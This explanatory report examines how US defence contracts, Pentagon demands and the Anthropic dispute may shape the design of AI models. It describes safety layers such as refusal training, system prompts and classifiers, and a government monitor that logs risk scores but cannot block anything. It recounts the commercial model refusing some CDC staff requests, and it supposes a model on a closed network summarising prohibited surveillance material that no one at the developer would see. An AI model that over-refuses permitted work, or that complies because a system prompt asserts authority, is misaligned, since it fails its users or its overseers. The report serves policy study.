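# How government and defence ties may shape the design of AI models

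## The ties between governments and AI developers, and where a model's behaviour is decided

A small number of companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge quantities of text and can answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Governments buy these models, take advice from the companies, test their products and write rules for them. In 2026 the US government tried to exclude one of the companies from all government work.

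These dealings may change the models themselves. A government might want a model that refuses more or fewer requests, and its testers might find a weakness that the developer then fixes for every customer. The dealings may also leave the models unchanged and only determine who uses them. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, and much of it concerns the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

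### Kinds of tie

The simplest tie is a purchase. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the US government, announced a deal to supply a model called Claude Gov to all three branches, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov is a government version of Claude, Anthropic's general model, meaning that its behaviour or limits differ from those of the commercial product. In many other purchases, the government buys the commercial product as it is.

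A prototype agreement, formally called an "other transaction agreement", pays for development. The Decoder describes it as a flexible contract outside standard federal procurement rules. Anthropic signed a two-year prototype agreement with the Pentagon, agreeing to build working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so the Pentagon's data is used to make the product. Outsiders have trouble following such deals because, as Poulson points out, they are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the public database of federal awards.

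Board appointments and testing agreements also tie AI developers to governments. Poulson describes how OpenAI recruited Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, to its board before winning a $3.5 million contract with that command. In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, R&D World reported. Such agreements allow government staff to examine a model without their government buying anything.

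Regulation applies to AI developers whether or not they sell to governments. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose.

The Pentagon can also threaten to exclude AI developers, because US law allows it to bar a supplier from certain systems and contracts after a formal finding of "supply chain risk". Under one of the two statutes concerned, this means the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information product to disrupt or spy on its use, according to the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In February 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude or receive this designation. Two courts have since reached opposite results,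 each under a different statute, and Anthropic has petitioned against the unfavourable ruling, as Morse explains in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

### From Project Maven to the July 2025 awards

In September 2017 Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its AI tools to analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter the following April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the work, and that a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that the company would let the deal lapse in March 2019, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Executives had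 played down the contract as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

Google then published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The employees in 2018 had objected to the customer and the purpose of the work, and they got their way when Google left Maven, which continued with other suppliers.

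By 2025 the Pentagon wanted the developers' general-purpose models. On 14 July its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The office said it aimed to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps with little supervision, across a variety of military missions (CDAO, 2025). The Pentagon had already announced OpenAI's award in June (Breaking Defense, 2025).

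The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon legally committed just under $2 million at the time of the award, according to a June 2025 report by Breaking Defense. HigherGov, a site that collects procurement data, still listed a potential value of $1,999,999 after the Pentagon had extended the agreement to June 2027. That listing could easily miss money added elsewhere, but anyone arguing that $200 million bought a change in a model would first need to know how much of it the Pentagon spent.

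The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of the agreements, many heavily redacted, which were obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. All four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. In return they could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and benchmark datasets, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring a model. A developer that has a customer's benchmarks can train its models to do well on them. The Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in fields such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, so it at least wanted to affect the product. It is unclear from the phrase whether the models themselves would be refined or only the software built around them.

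The companies could also influence the Pentagon under these terms, because they were to forecast the risks of their own future models for it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that such forecasts have so far offered little evidence and tend to stress risks that suit the companies.

The Pentagon has since taken on more suppliers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks, as Martin reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026).

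### Where a model's behaviour is set

What a model does with a request depends on decisions that people took at different times, some of them months before the request arrived.

The earliest decisions about a model's behaviour concern its training. A developer first trains the model on a very large amount of text, and the choice of text affects what the model knows and which assumptions shape its answers. The developer then fine-tunes the model with selected examples and graded answers. Most refusals originate in fine-tuning, when the trainers reward the model for declining certain requests. This behaviour becomes part of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A customer cannot switch it off like a filter, and removing it reliably takes more training. The D.C. Circuit gives the example of Anthropic disabling Claude from helping to make biological, chemical,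 nuclear or radiological weapons.

Some developers also write down the principles they want a model to follow. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the court that training on it makes Claude follow norms such as "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance" and respect for privacy and political freedom. Because the document takes effect through training, editing a sentence can change the next model's conduct on many subjects at once, but it doesn't affect a model that is already finished.

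A system prompt is much easier to change than a model's weights. It is a set of instructions that the developer, or the customer's own software, places before the user's messages, usually hidden from the user. An agency might use it to tell the model that every user is a trained analyst with legal authority for the work. This can change the model's answers considerably without changing its weights.

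Classifiers are programs, separate from the model, that score its inputs or outputs and can flag or block them. Together with monitoring and similar controls, they make up the safety stack. The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. According to the Northern District of California ruling, Claude Gov has a more limited system, in which a monitor records risk scores for prompts but cannot stop anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

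The usage policy is the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do, and it does not change the model itself. As of January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its commercial one. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that these limits were purely contractual because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

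That last fact follows from where the model runs. A developer that serves a model from its own cloud can watch for misuse, change the safeguards overnight and cut a customer off. It may be unable to do any of this when the model runs on a customer's closed network. A model on a device such as a laptop or a drone can work without a connection, but the device limits the model's size. A Google researcher told Nolan that today's large models are too big and too slow to embed in a drone. The systems around a model also affect what it can do. One US official told Vincent, for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), that they could not build agents or connect the model to an email inbox on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The official said they could do as much in twenty minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government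 systems.

### One request, start to finish

Suppose an intelligence analyst pastes in a hundred intercepted messages and asks for a one-page summary.

If the fine-tuning examples taught the model to avoid private correspondence obtained without consent, it may refuse to summarise the messages, whoever the analyst is. Written principles can support either response, since respect for privacy weighs against the request and helpfulness weighs for it. A system prompt that describes the user as an authorised analyst with lawfully collected foreign messages may make the model more likely to comply. On a commercial service, the classifier could block the summary even after the model had written it, whereas a monitor like Claude Gov's would log a score and let the text through. The usage policy for the Pentagon allows this work, whatever the model or classifier does. If everything runs on a closed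 network, nobody at the developer learns of the request.

A contract can permit a task that the model still refuses. Something close to this happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, where the commercial Claude refused some staff prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The Northern District of California found no evidence that the agency considered the limits malicious or even negligent. Built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks for government users, and the D.C. Circuit treated this as part of the case for exclusion.

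The reverse can happen too. If the messages came from Americans instead of foreigners, and the request were repeated across millions of people, the usage policy would forbid it. But each batch would still be much like the foreign one, a hundred short texts and an instruction to summarise, with nothing that reliably showed the writers' nationality or the scale of the operation. A model that summarised the foreign messages would probably summarise the American ones, and on a closed network only the customer's own rules and overseers could prevent it. This is an inference from how these arrangements work, not a report of an actual case.

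### Influence on design

A government influences the design of a model when its dealings with the developer change how the developer trains, instructs or filters the model, or which risks it works on first, compared with what it would otherwise have done. Influence on use is narrower. It changes who may use a model and for what purposes, but not the model itself. Rewriting a usage policy to allow foreign intelligence work is influence on use. Influence on design can make a model more or less restrictive. It includes retraining the model to stop refusing such work, and also strengthening a safeguard because government testers broke it.

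Documents from the same lawsuit show that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). A refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that a model declines, so this was a request about the model's design. Both parties said that the documents were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. The documents are therefore decent evidence that somebody at the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but they are not evidence that OpenAI changed a model.

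According to a legal researcher whom Nolan interviewed, Google's 2026 agreement obliges the company to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. This agreement is harder to classify because the promise concerns design but has no effect on any model until the government invokes it. A change might also stay in a government version or spread to the product that everyone else buys. Such spread, called spillover, would affect far more people.

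The main difficulty is that nobody can directly observe what a developer would otherwise have done. Anthropic made its model more usable for the disease control agency after the agency's staff ran into refusals, but a large hospital group with the same complaint might have got the same help. Google dropped its weapons pledge five months before its Pentagon award, so the award cannot have caused the change, but the hope of such awards or a general shift of opinion in the industry could have.

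Governments can also get compliant models through a selection effect, by buying from willing suppliers rather than changing any model. Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. Companies also choose whether to sell to governments. Bowne (2023), a military lawyer, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for the doctoral thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. They generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer and its ordinary procurement rules as the obstacle. They preferred quick, flexible, negotiated contracts, much like the agreements of July 2025. If firms sort themselves in this way, those that sign may have differed from the rest before any official asked them for anything.

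Researchers can look for substitutes for the missing comparison, but each is flawed. Models from before and after a contract will differ for many reasons, because developers replace their models every few months. Comparing a government version with its commercial counterpart is cleaner, but it cannot detect spillover, which would change both. Comparing companies is hard because four leading American developers all had awards by the same summer, leaving few similar firms without one. Anthropic's exclusion in 2026 did separate one developer from the others, but the Pentagon excluded it over the same limits that researchers would want to explain.

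## What theory predicts about a powerful customer's influence

Different kinds of government influence should have different observable effects on developers. If developers give in to the government for money, those that earn the largest share of their revenue from it should give in most. If they give in out of fear, they should change course after watching a rival suffer. Economists and sociologists developed most of these explanations decades before companies began selling language models, so there is already evidence from other industries for some of them.

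### Dependence on a customer

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations*. An organisation needs things that others control, such as money, materials or permission to operate. Whoever controls one of these can make demands in return, and the organisation complies to survive. The theory's idea of power comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson. As Davis and Cobb (2009) summarise his argument in *Resource Dependence Theory*, A has power over B if A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere. Each can have power over the other, as when General Motors could not readily buy car bodies in volume from anyone but Fisher Body, and Fisher had no other customer of that size.

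Two of the book's own studies concern governments. Israeli managers whose firms sold more to the government said they would give up more profit to invest in a development area the government had created. American defence contractors that depended more on government sales replied more favourably to women asking about jobs, at a time when the government wanted its contractors to hire women. In both cases the firms seem to have responded to something the government wanted beyond the goods it was buying. But these are correlations, and giving a willing answer is easier than investing or hiring.

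The theory also implies that a customer matters more to a firm with few other customers. *Interorganizational Determinants of Promotion*, a study of elite American law firms, supports this. The firms promoted more women to partner when women held senior posts at their corporate clients, and the effect was stronger at firms with few clients.

Other parts of the theory have weaker support. Davis and Cobb point out that the book's work on mergers and shared directors compared whole industries, and a pattern among industries may not hold among firms. The book also reports how often competitors shared directors, although US law has banned this since 1914 and the true number was zero. Its industry categories were so broad that a paint maker and a drug company counted as competitors. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) discusses Pfeffer's own later worry that the theory had become little more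 than an appealing metaphor.

The theory predicts that AI developers with the most government revenue will concede the most, starting with whatever officials can check, such as a refusal rate. One early comparison does not fit this prediction. Google is far larger than Anthropic, so the same Pentagon award meant less to it, yet Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters on request, while Anthropic would not give up two limits on use. However, Google may have more government business of other kinds.

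### What the award was worth to Anthropic

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or an average of at most $25 million a quarter. The company's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion a year later, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The agreement could therefore have supplied about 1.8% of revenue in the quarter when it began. The same amount would have been about 0.15% a year later, though by then the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with the company. Both shares are probably too high, because the Pentagon may have paid less than the ceiling. At the 15% adjusted operating margin that Anthropic reported for the later quarter, $25 million of sales would produce less than $4 million of profit.

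Anthropic stood to lose much more from exclusion than it could earn from the award. In March 2026 its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of that year's revenue from Pentagon work alone were at risk, as quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. That is more than the award could have paid in a year, presumably because the military also used Claude through other companies, such as the software contractor Palantir. Rao said the government's actions could cost "multiple billions of dollars" across the whole business. If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would average $500 million a quarter, or twenty times the most the award could pay.

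Rao was arguing for a court order, and the estimate depended on how customers would interpret the government's actions. An Anthropic lawyer told a court that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). But in April the D.C. Circuit described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic's revenue then rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third. It might have risen faster without the dispute, but the damage was clearly not crippling.

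The calculation leaves out several things that a government can give or withhold, including reputation and other public revenue from civilian agencies, states and allied countries. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection.

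Resource dependence theorists distinguish the size of an exchange from how badly an organisation would manage without it. Electricity is a small part of an office's costs, but the office cannot work without it. Similarly, permits and export policy may matter more to an AI company than the size of its government contracts. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and data centres need permits. In the United States, local and state authorities issue many of these permits, so the Pentagon has little direct hold over them.

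The federal government controls export policy. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers to ensure compliance, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions, but it had temporarily stopped sales of both models without being a party to any contract. A developer that wanted to stay on good terms with the government would be considering far more than $25 million a quarter.

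### Buyers with a choice of suppliers

Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. The American market for classified military AI work is close to one, with the Pentagon as the buyer. AI as a whole has other buyers, and Bowne notes that commercial firms pay for most of its development and build it for civilian uses, unlike earlier military technologies. Because several developers can supply similar models for classified work, the Pentagon loses little by turning one away. Each developer expects a rival to accept whatever it refuses, so all of them may accept terms that none of them likes.

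Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described this pressure to employees in March 2026. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to tolerate the company's safety stack, but expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". If buyer power is influencing suppliers, their terms should move towards those of the most willing supplier, and faster as the models become easier to swap. A supplier that the Pentagon could not replace should be able to keep its own terms.

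Anthropic briefly looked like a supplier that could not easily be replaced. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. The Pentagon excluded the company anyway, which is hard to explain by bargaining strength alone. Two months later, the Pentagon reached agreements with seven other companies, which should have made any single supplier easier to replace.

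A buyer with this much choice can also choose suppliers whose terms already suit it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the government is "selecting which vendors participate" in building the AI systems it will depend on. The published terms would then look the same as if the Pentagon had pressed every supplier to change.

### Contracts in place of regulation

Governments have long used their purchases to set rules for private firms. Unlike earlier, voluntary schemes, a 1961 executive order required US federal contractors to take active steps against discrimination in hiring. The government could end contracts with firms that did not comply or bar them from future ones.

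Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the United States now governs military AI in a similar way, which she calls "regulation by contract". When an agency puts a condition in its standard terms, every supplier has to meet it, and so do the companies whose products the suppliers build on. Once enough of the industry complies, the condition works like a general rule that Congress never passed. The Pentagon is the federal government's biggest buyer of technology, and Axios says its requirements can spread beyond military systems in this way. The General Services Administration has drafted a clause that would extend "any lawful use" terms to civilian agencies.

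Identical wording across suppliers would suggest that a powerful customer's influence is spreading, as would changes at firms that sell only to other suppliers and, eventually, at firms with no public-sector customers. This explanation would look weak if each developer negotiated its own exceptions or kept every concession inside its government contract. There is some reason to expect that, because contracts bind only the parties who sign them, which is one of Tillipman's main objections to governing by contract.

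### Punishing one developer

A government can also influence firms it has no quarrel with by making an example of another. The economist Reinhard Selten analysed a commercial version in 1978, in which a chain with shops in twenty towns faces a possible competitor in each town in turn. A price war against the first would cost the chain money but might frighten off the rest. Selten showed that this threat is less convincing than it looks, because the chain has no reason to fight in the last town, where there is nobody left to frighten. The last competitor can work this out, so a fight in the nineteenth town would not deter it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Economists later showed that the threat can work if competitors suspect that the chain might fight even at a loss.

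By this reasoning, an expensive punishment of one developer should influence the others most when they are unsure how far officials will go. In its complaint, quoted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, Anthropic says the Pentagon told it to "get on board" or "pay a price". Anthropic also says it had offered to help the department move to another provider. A customer that only wanted a more compliant model could have accepted that offer. A government that wanted other developers to notice would probably go further, but going further also fits the Pentagon's stated concern that Anthropic might interfere with systems still in use.

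The punishment also reached companies that build on Claude. Figma, which makes design software, told investors that the dispute could harm its government sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Such companies have a reason to choose a model whose developer is unlikely to fall out with officials, which gives developers a commercial reason to avoid disputes.

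If deterrence works, other developers should have loosened their limits after February 2026, perhaps in areas where nobody had asked them to. Changes they had already planned would not count. The early signs are mixed. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the designation, but the talks had begun a few days earlier, though perhaps not before the threat. Within days OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance, after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Fear of the Pentagon alone would have produced the opposite change. Anthropic told investors in October that it might remain a target and had no plans to change its behaviour, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). That does not rule out deterrence, because punishing one company can influence others even if the punished company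 does not change.

### Influence from companies, and shared beliefs

Companies may also influence the government. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a pattern scholars call regulatory capture. In AI, capture might start with a shortage of expertise. Officials who cannot evaluate a frontier model might ask the developers for advice, forecasts and staff, get used to the developers' view of which risks matter, and then write requirements that the developers already meet.

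Board appointments are one way a powerful customer can gain influence over a firm. Davis and Cobb describe how firms that rely on government contracts may recruit former senators and cabinet members for their contacts and the legitimacy they bring. Resource dependence theorists call this co-optation and see it as the firm trading some control for support. A former general on a developer's board might therefore represent the company's views to the government or the government's views to the company, and the appointment alone isn't enough to tell which.

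If developers had captured the government, official requirements would match a product already on sale or burden smaller rivals. Terms that the government's own advisers opposed would be evidence against capture. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, and seven months later the Pentagon moved to exclude it, so the advisory role gave the company little protection, though its competitors may have done better. Capture also makes every other mechanism harder to study, because when a model closely matches a government's requirements, officials may only have copied those requirements from the developer.

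Developers and officials may also agree without pressure. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations become alike partly because their professionals have similar training and move between them. People who share a view of national security could design similar models with or without a contract. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and commits itself to working with free societies against this.

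If developers change their models because they share the government's beliefs, they would likely make the changes before anyone asks and keep them after a contract ends. Changes that start and end with a contract would suggest money or pressure instead. A developer and a government that strongly agree on national security can still disagree about particular uses, as Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon shows.

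### A customer that demands more safety

So far the government has mostly appeared as a customer that wants fewer limits, but it could also make models safer. Michael Porter, a business scholar, argued in 1990 that demanding customers push firms to improve, because a product that satisfies the strictest buyer will usually satisfy the others. A military that expects adversaries to attack its systems has good reason to want a model that resists manipulation, reports its uncertainty and behaves the same way in the field as in testing. A developer that fixes weaknesses to win this customer might then sell the improved model to everyone.

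This works only if the customer insists on testing, and the American evidence on that is discouraging. *Governance as a “Blocker”* reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. Tillipman quotes the strategy's claim that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

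Congress has been stricter about security. The defence authorisation law for 2026 required the Pentagon to review how it secures AI systems, identify gaps and report by the end of August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. But a review does not set requirements for suppliers. Better evidence of a customer's influence would be a security standard that suppliers had to improve their models to pass, followed by the same improvements in the commercial product.

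### When a change reaches everyone

Whether a change requested by a government also reaches the commercial model depends largely on three costs. Refusing the request costs the developer the value of the government's business, *V*. Building and maintaining a separate version costs *S*, which includes repeating the training and testing with each new release. Changing the common model costs *L*, which includes lost commercial sales and any harm from misuse that the developer takes into account. A developer that only wants to keep its costs down will choose the option that costs least, so the change reaches everyone when *L* is smaller than both *V* and *S*.

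Suppose *V* is the $25 million a quarter from the Pentagon award, and a separate version would cost $5 million a quarter, an invented figure. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, changing the common model would have been cheaper than making a separate version as long as the change drove away less than 0.36% of sales. A year later, the limit would have been 0.03%. As commercial sales grow, a developer has more to lose from a change that other customers dislike, and more reason to limit that change to a separate version.

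The cost of a separate version also depends on which part of the system has to change. A usage policy for one customer costs little beyond lawyers' time, and a special system prompt also costs little. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) reports that White House budget office guidance from December 2025 describes system prompts as controls that an organisation can layer on top of a base model. Fine-tuning a government version costs more, because the developer has to repeat it and check for side effects whenever the base model changes. Changing the original training data for one customer would mean building a second model from scratch. Few customers are worth that expense, so the developer would have to either refuse the request or change the model for everyone.

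Organisations also tend to choose the least burdensome way to comply. *Organizational Response to Environmental Pressures* (1979) predicted that employers under pressure to hire women and minorities would do so, but would place them where it burdened the organisation least, whatever the policy's goals. A developer under similar pressure might add a paragraph to a system prompt instead of changing the model's training. Officials would see fewer refusals, and the commercial model would stay the same.

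*L* is negative when the change would please other customers too. If a government tester finds a way to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, the developer gains by fixing it everywhere. The developer also gains by fixing needless refusals of questions about disease. Loosening a model's limits on weapons is different, because doing so everywhere would give the public the same help. Spillover should therefore consist mostly of changes that commercial customers would have welcomed anyway, which are also the hardest to attribute to a government.

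## What defence contracts ask of models

### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum from Hegseth to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders. Most of it concerns speed, data and computing power. Hegseth dealt with model behaviour in one paragraph near the end, under a heading that rejects "utopian idealism" in favour of "hard-nosed realism".

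Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers. The CDAO had 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a primary criterion for choosing what to buy. This is a demand about how models are designed, but Hegseth did not define objectivity, so the demand's effect depends on what the benchmarks measure.

Hegseth also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This requirement covers how a model may be used, so a model trained to decline questions about air strikes would still decline them. The memorandum contains nothing about refusals, classifiers or system prompts, although a classified annex covers some further projects.

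Other orders in the memorandum could change models indirectly. Hegseth told the CDAO to get the newest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. A developer with a separate government version would have to fine-tune and retest it within a month for each release. Some developers may find it easier to sell the Pentagon their commercial model with its refusals intact, while others may adjust the model they sell to all customers until the Pentagon accepts it.

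Officials must also base decisions about which AI systems to keep funding mainly on how much people use them and how much they help missions. Staff will probably stop using a model that often refuses requests, so a developer could lose business over refusals even if no contract mentions them. Hegseth also wants systems whose components can be replaced quickly, which could make it easier for the Pentagon to swap that model for a rival's.

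### One clause, different models

The Pentagon was already asking for "all lawful uses" terms on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that Google and xAI had agreed to these terms and had "even removed some model-level restrictions". OpenAI also accepted the clause but supplied the public version of ChatGPT with its standard guardrails, so the model could still refuse some prompts.

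If this is right, the clause did not determine how the models behaved, since three companies agreed to it and only two loosened their models. The reported changes at Google and xAI would also be among the few direct examples of influence on design. However, Albergotti did not identify the restrictions or explain how the companies removed them. Removing "model-level restrictions" could mean turning off a filter for offensive language or retraining a model to answer questions about weapons, which is a much bigger change.

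OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a "custom version" of ChatGPT, with safeguards in both the model and the platform "supporting all lawful uses". OpenAI did not explain what was customised. It may have been only the hosting, since the product runs in a government cloud. OpenAI promised not to use the Pentagon's data to train or improve its public or commercial models. This rules out one way the military work could affect those models, but OpenAI's engineers could still apply what they learn from military users to other products.

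### The released contracts

The contract documents that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit should be better evidence than announcements. They cover the July 2025 agreements and later amendments. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, has put them online.

The Intercept reported that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Almost any useful software would fit that description, including an unmodified commercial model with a new interface. The Pentagon later added more specific items to its list of purchases, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Those descriptions are the parts of the contracts most likely to specify a change to a model.

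Public spending records don't show what work the amendments to OpenAI's agreement added. The potential value that HigherGov lists for the agreement rose by one dollar when the Pentagon extended it.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of machine learning at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents cast doubt on the companies' stated limits. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they firmly oppose some uses of autonomous weapons, yet they had signed contracts that listed "autonomous systems" as an area for refining their models. The contracts do not necessarily contradict that position, because the military also uses autonomous systems to carry supplies and search for mines, but their general wording does not exclude weapons.

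### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents, an expanded version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003, is much more specific. It lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the work OpenAI would deliver, and defines mission models as OpenAI models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

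Biddle had good reasons to think this was the final contract. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only executed documents, not drafts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked about the clause, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it came from the signed version.

The lawyer withdrew this confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant at the Pentagon, then told The Intercept that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract. Tiedeman thought the document might be a draft but was unsure. He promised a full account of the error, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would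 follow, but gave no definite date.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. He added that OpenAI "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, made a narrower denial, saying only that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. His statement would still be true if a clause containing the phrase had been in force from 6 February until a later amendment replaced it.

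OpenAI's account is probably correct. It is specific, and the government could disprove it by releasing the signed text, as its lawyer has promised to do. It also fits the 6 February document, if the negotiators kept the number P00003 while they edited the wording and an official later released the wrong file. But the people who say the clause was only a draft are the ones it embarrasses, and neither side gave The Intercept the correct version.

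OpenAI appears to have agreed to refine some kind of model for the Pentagon, even if it refused the original definition of mission models during the negotiation. The version of the contract it signed on 27 February, for use on classified networks, has the same heading about testing and refining mission models. The government redacted everything under that heading, but it also redacted the descriptions of other deliverables, so the redaction is not evidence that the phrase about refusals was still there.

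It is also unclear how much the original definition would have required. A refusal rate depends on the requests, and the document did not describe them or set a maximum rate. The commercial ChatGPT might already pass if the Pentagon asked 1,000 questions about spare parts and fuel, but OpenAI would have to change the model's behaviour if the questions were about air strikes, since the commercial version refused when The Intercept asked it to prioritise drone strikes against enemy fighters.

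Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Biddle that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That may be too strong, because a developer could train a model to refuse very little and still run classifiers that block some of its answers. The model would have lost one layer of protection, and its behaviour would then depend on who controlled the remaining layers.

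If Evans is right, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to change a model's behaviour, and OpenAI refused but still got the contract. That counts against the idea that a supplier must accept whatever a powerful customer wants. However, the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic may have put OpenAI in an unusually strong bargaining position.

### OpenAI's published terms

On 28 February OpenAI published parts of its new agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI argued that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, because it did not rely on a usage policy alone. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud, keep "full discretion" over its safety stack, update the classifiers itself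 and involve staff with security clearances.

OpenAI also said that it would not supply "guardrails off" models and was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. It could still make smaller changes, such as training a model to answer more questions about weapons or intelligence, while keeping its classifiers running and describing its key safeguards as intact.

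The contract allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction is narrower than OpenAI's red line, because it does not stop the system from directing a particular weapon if no rule requires human control of that weapon.

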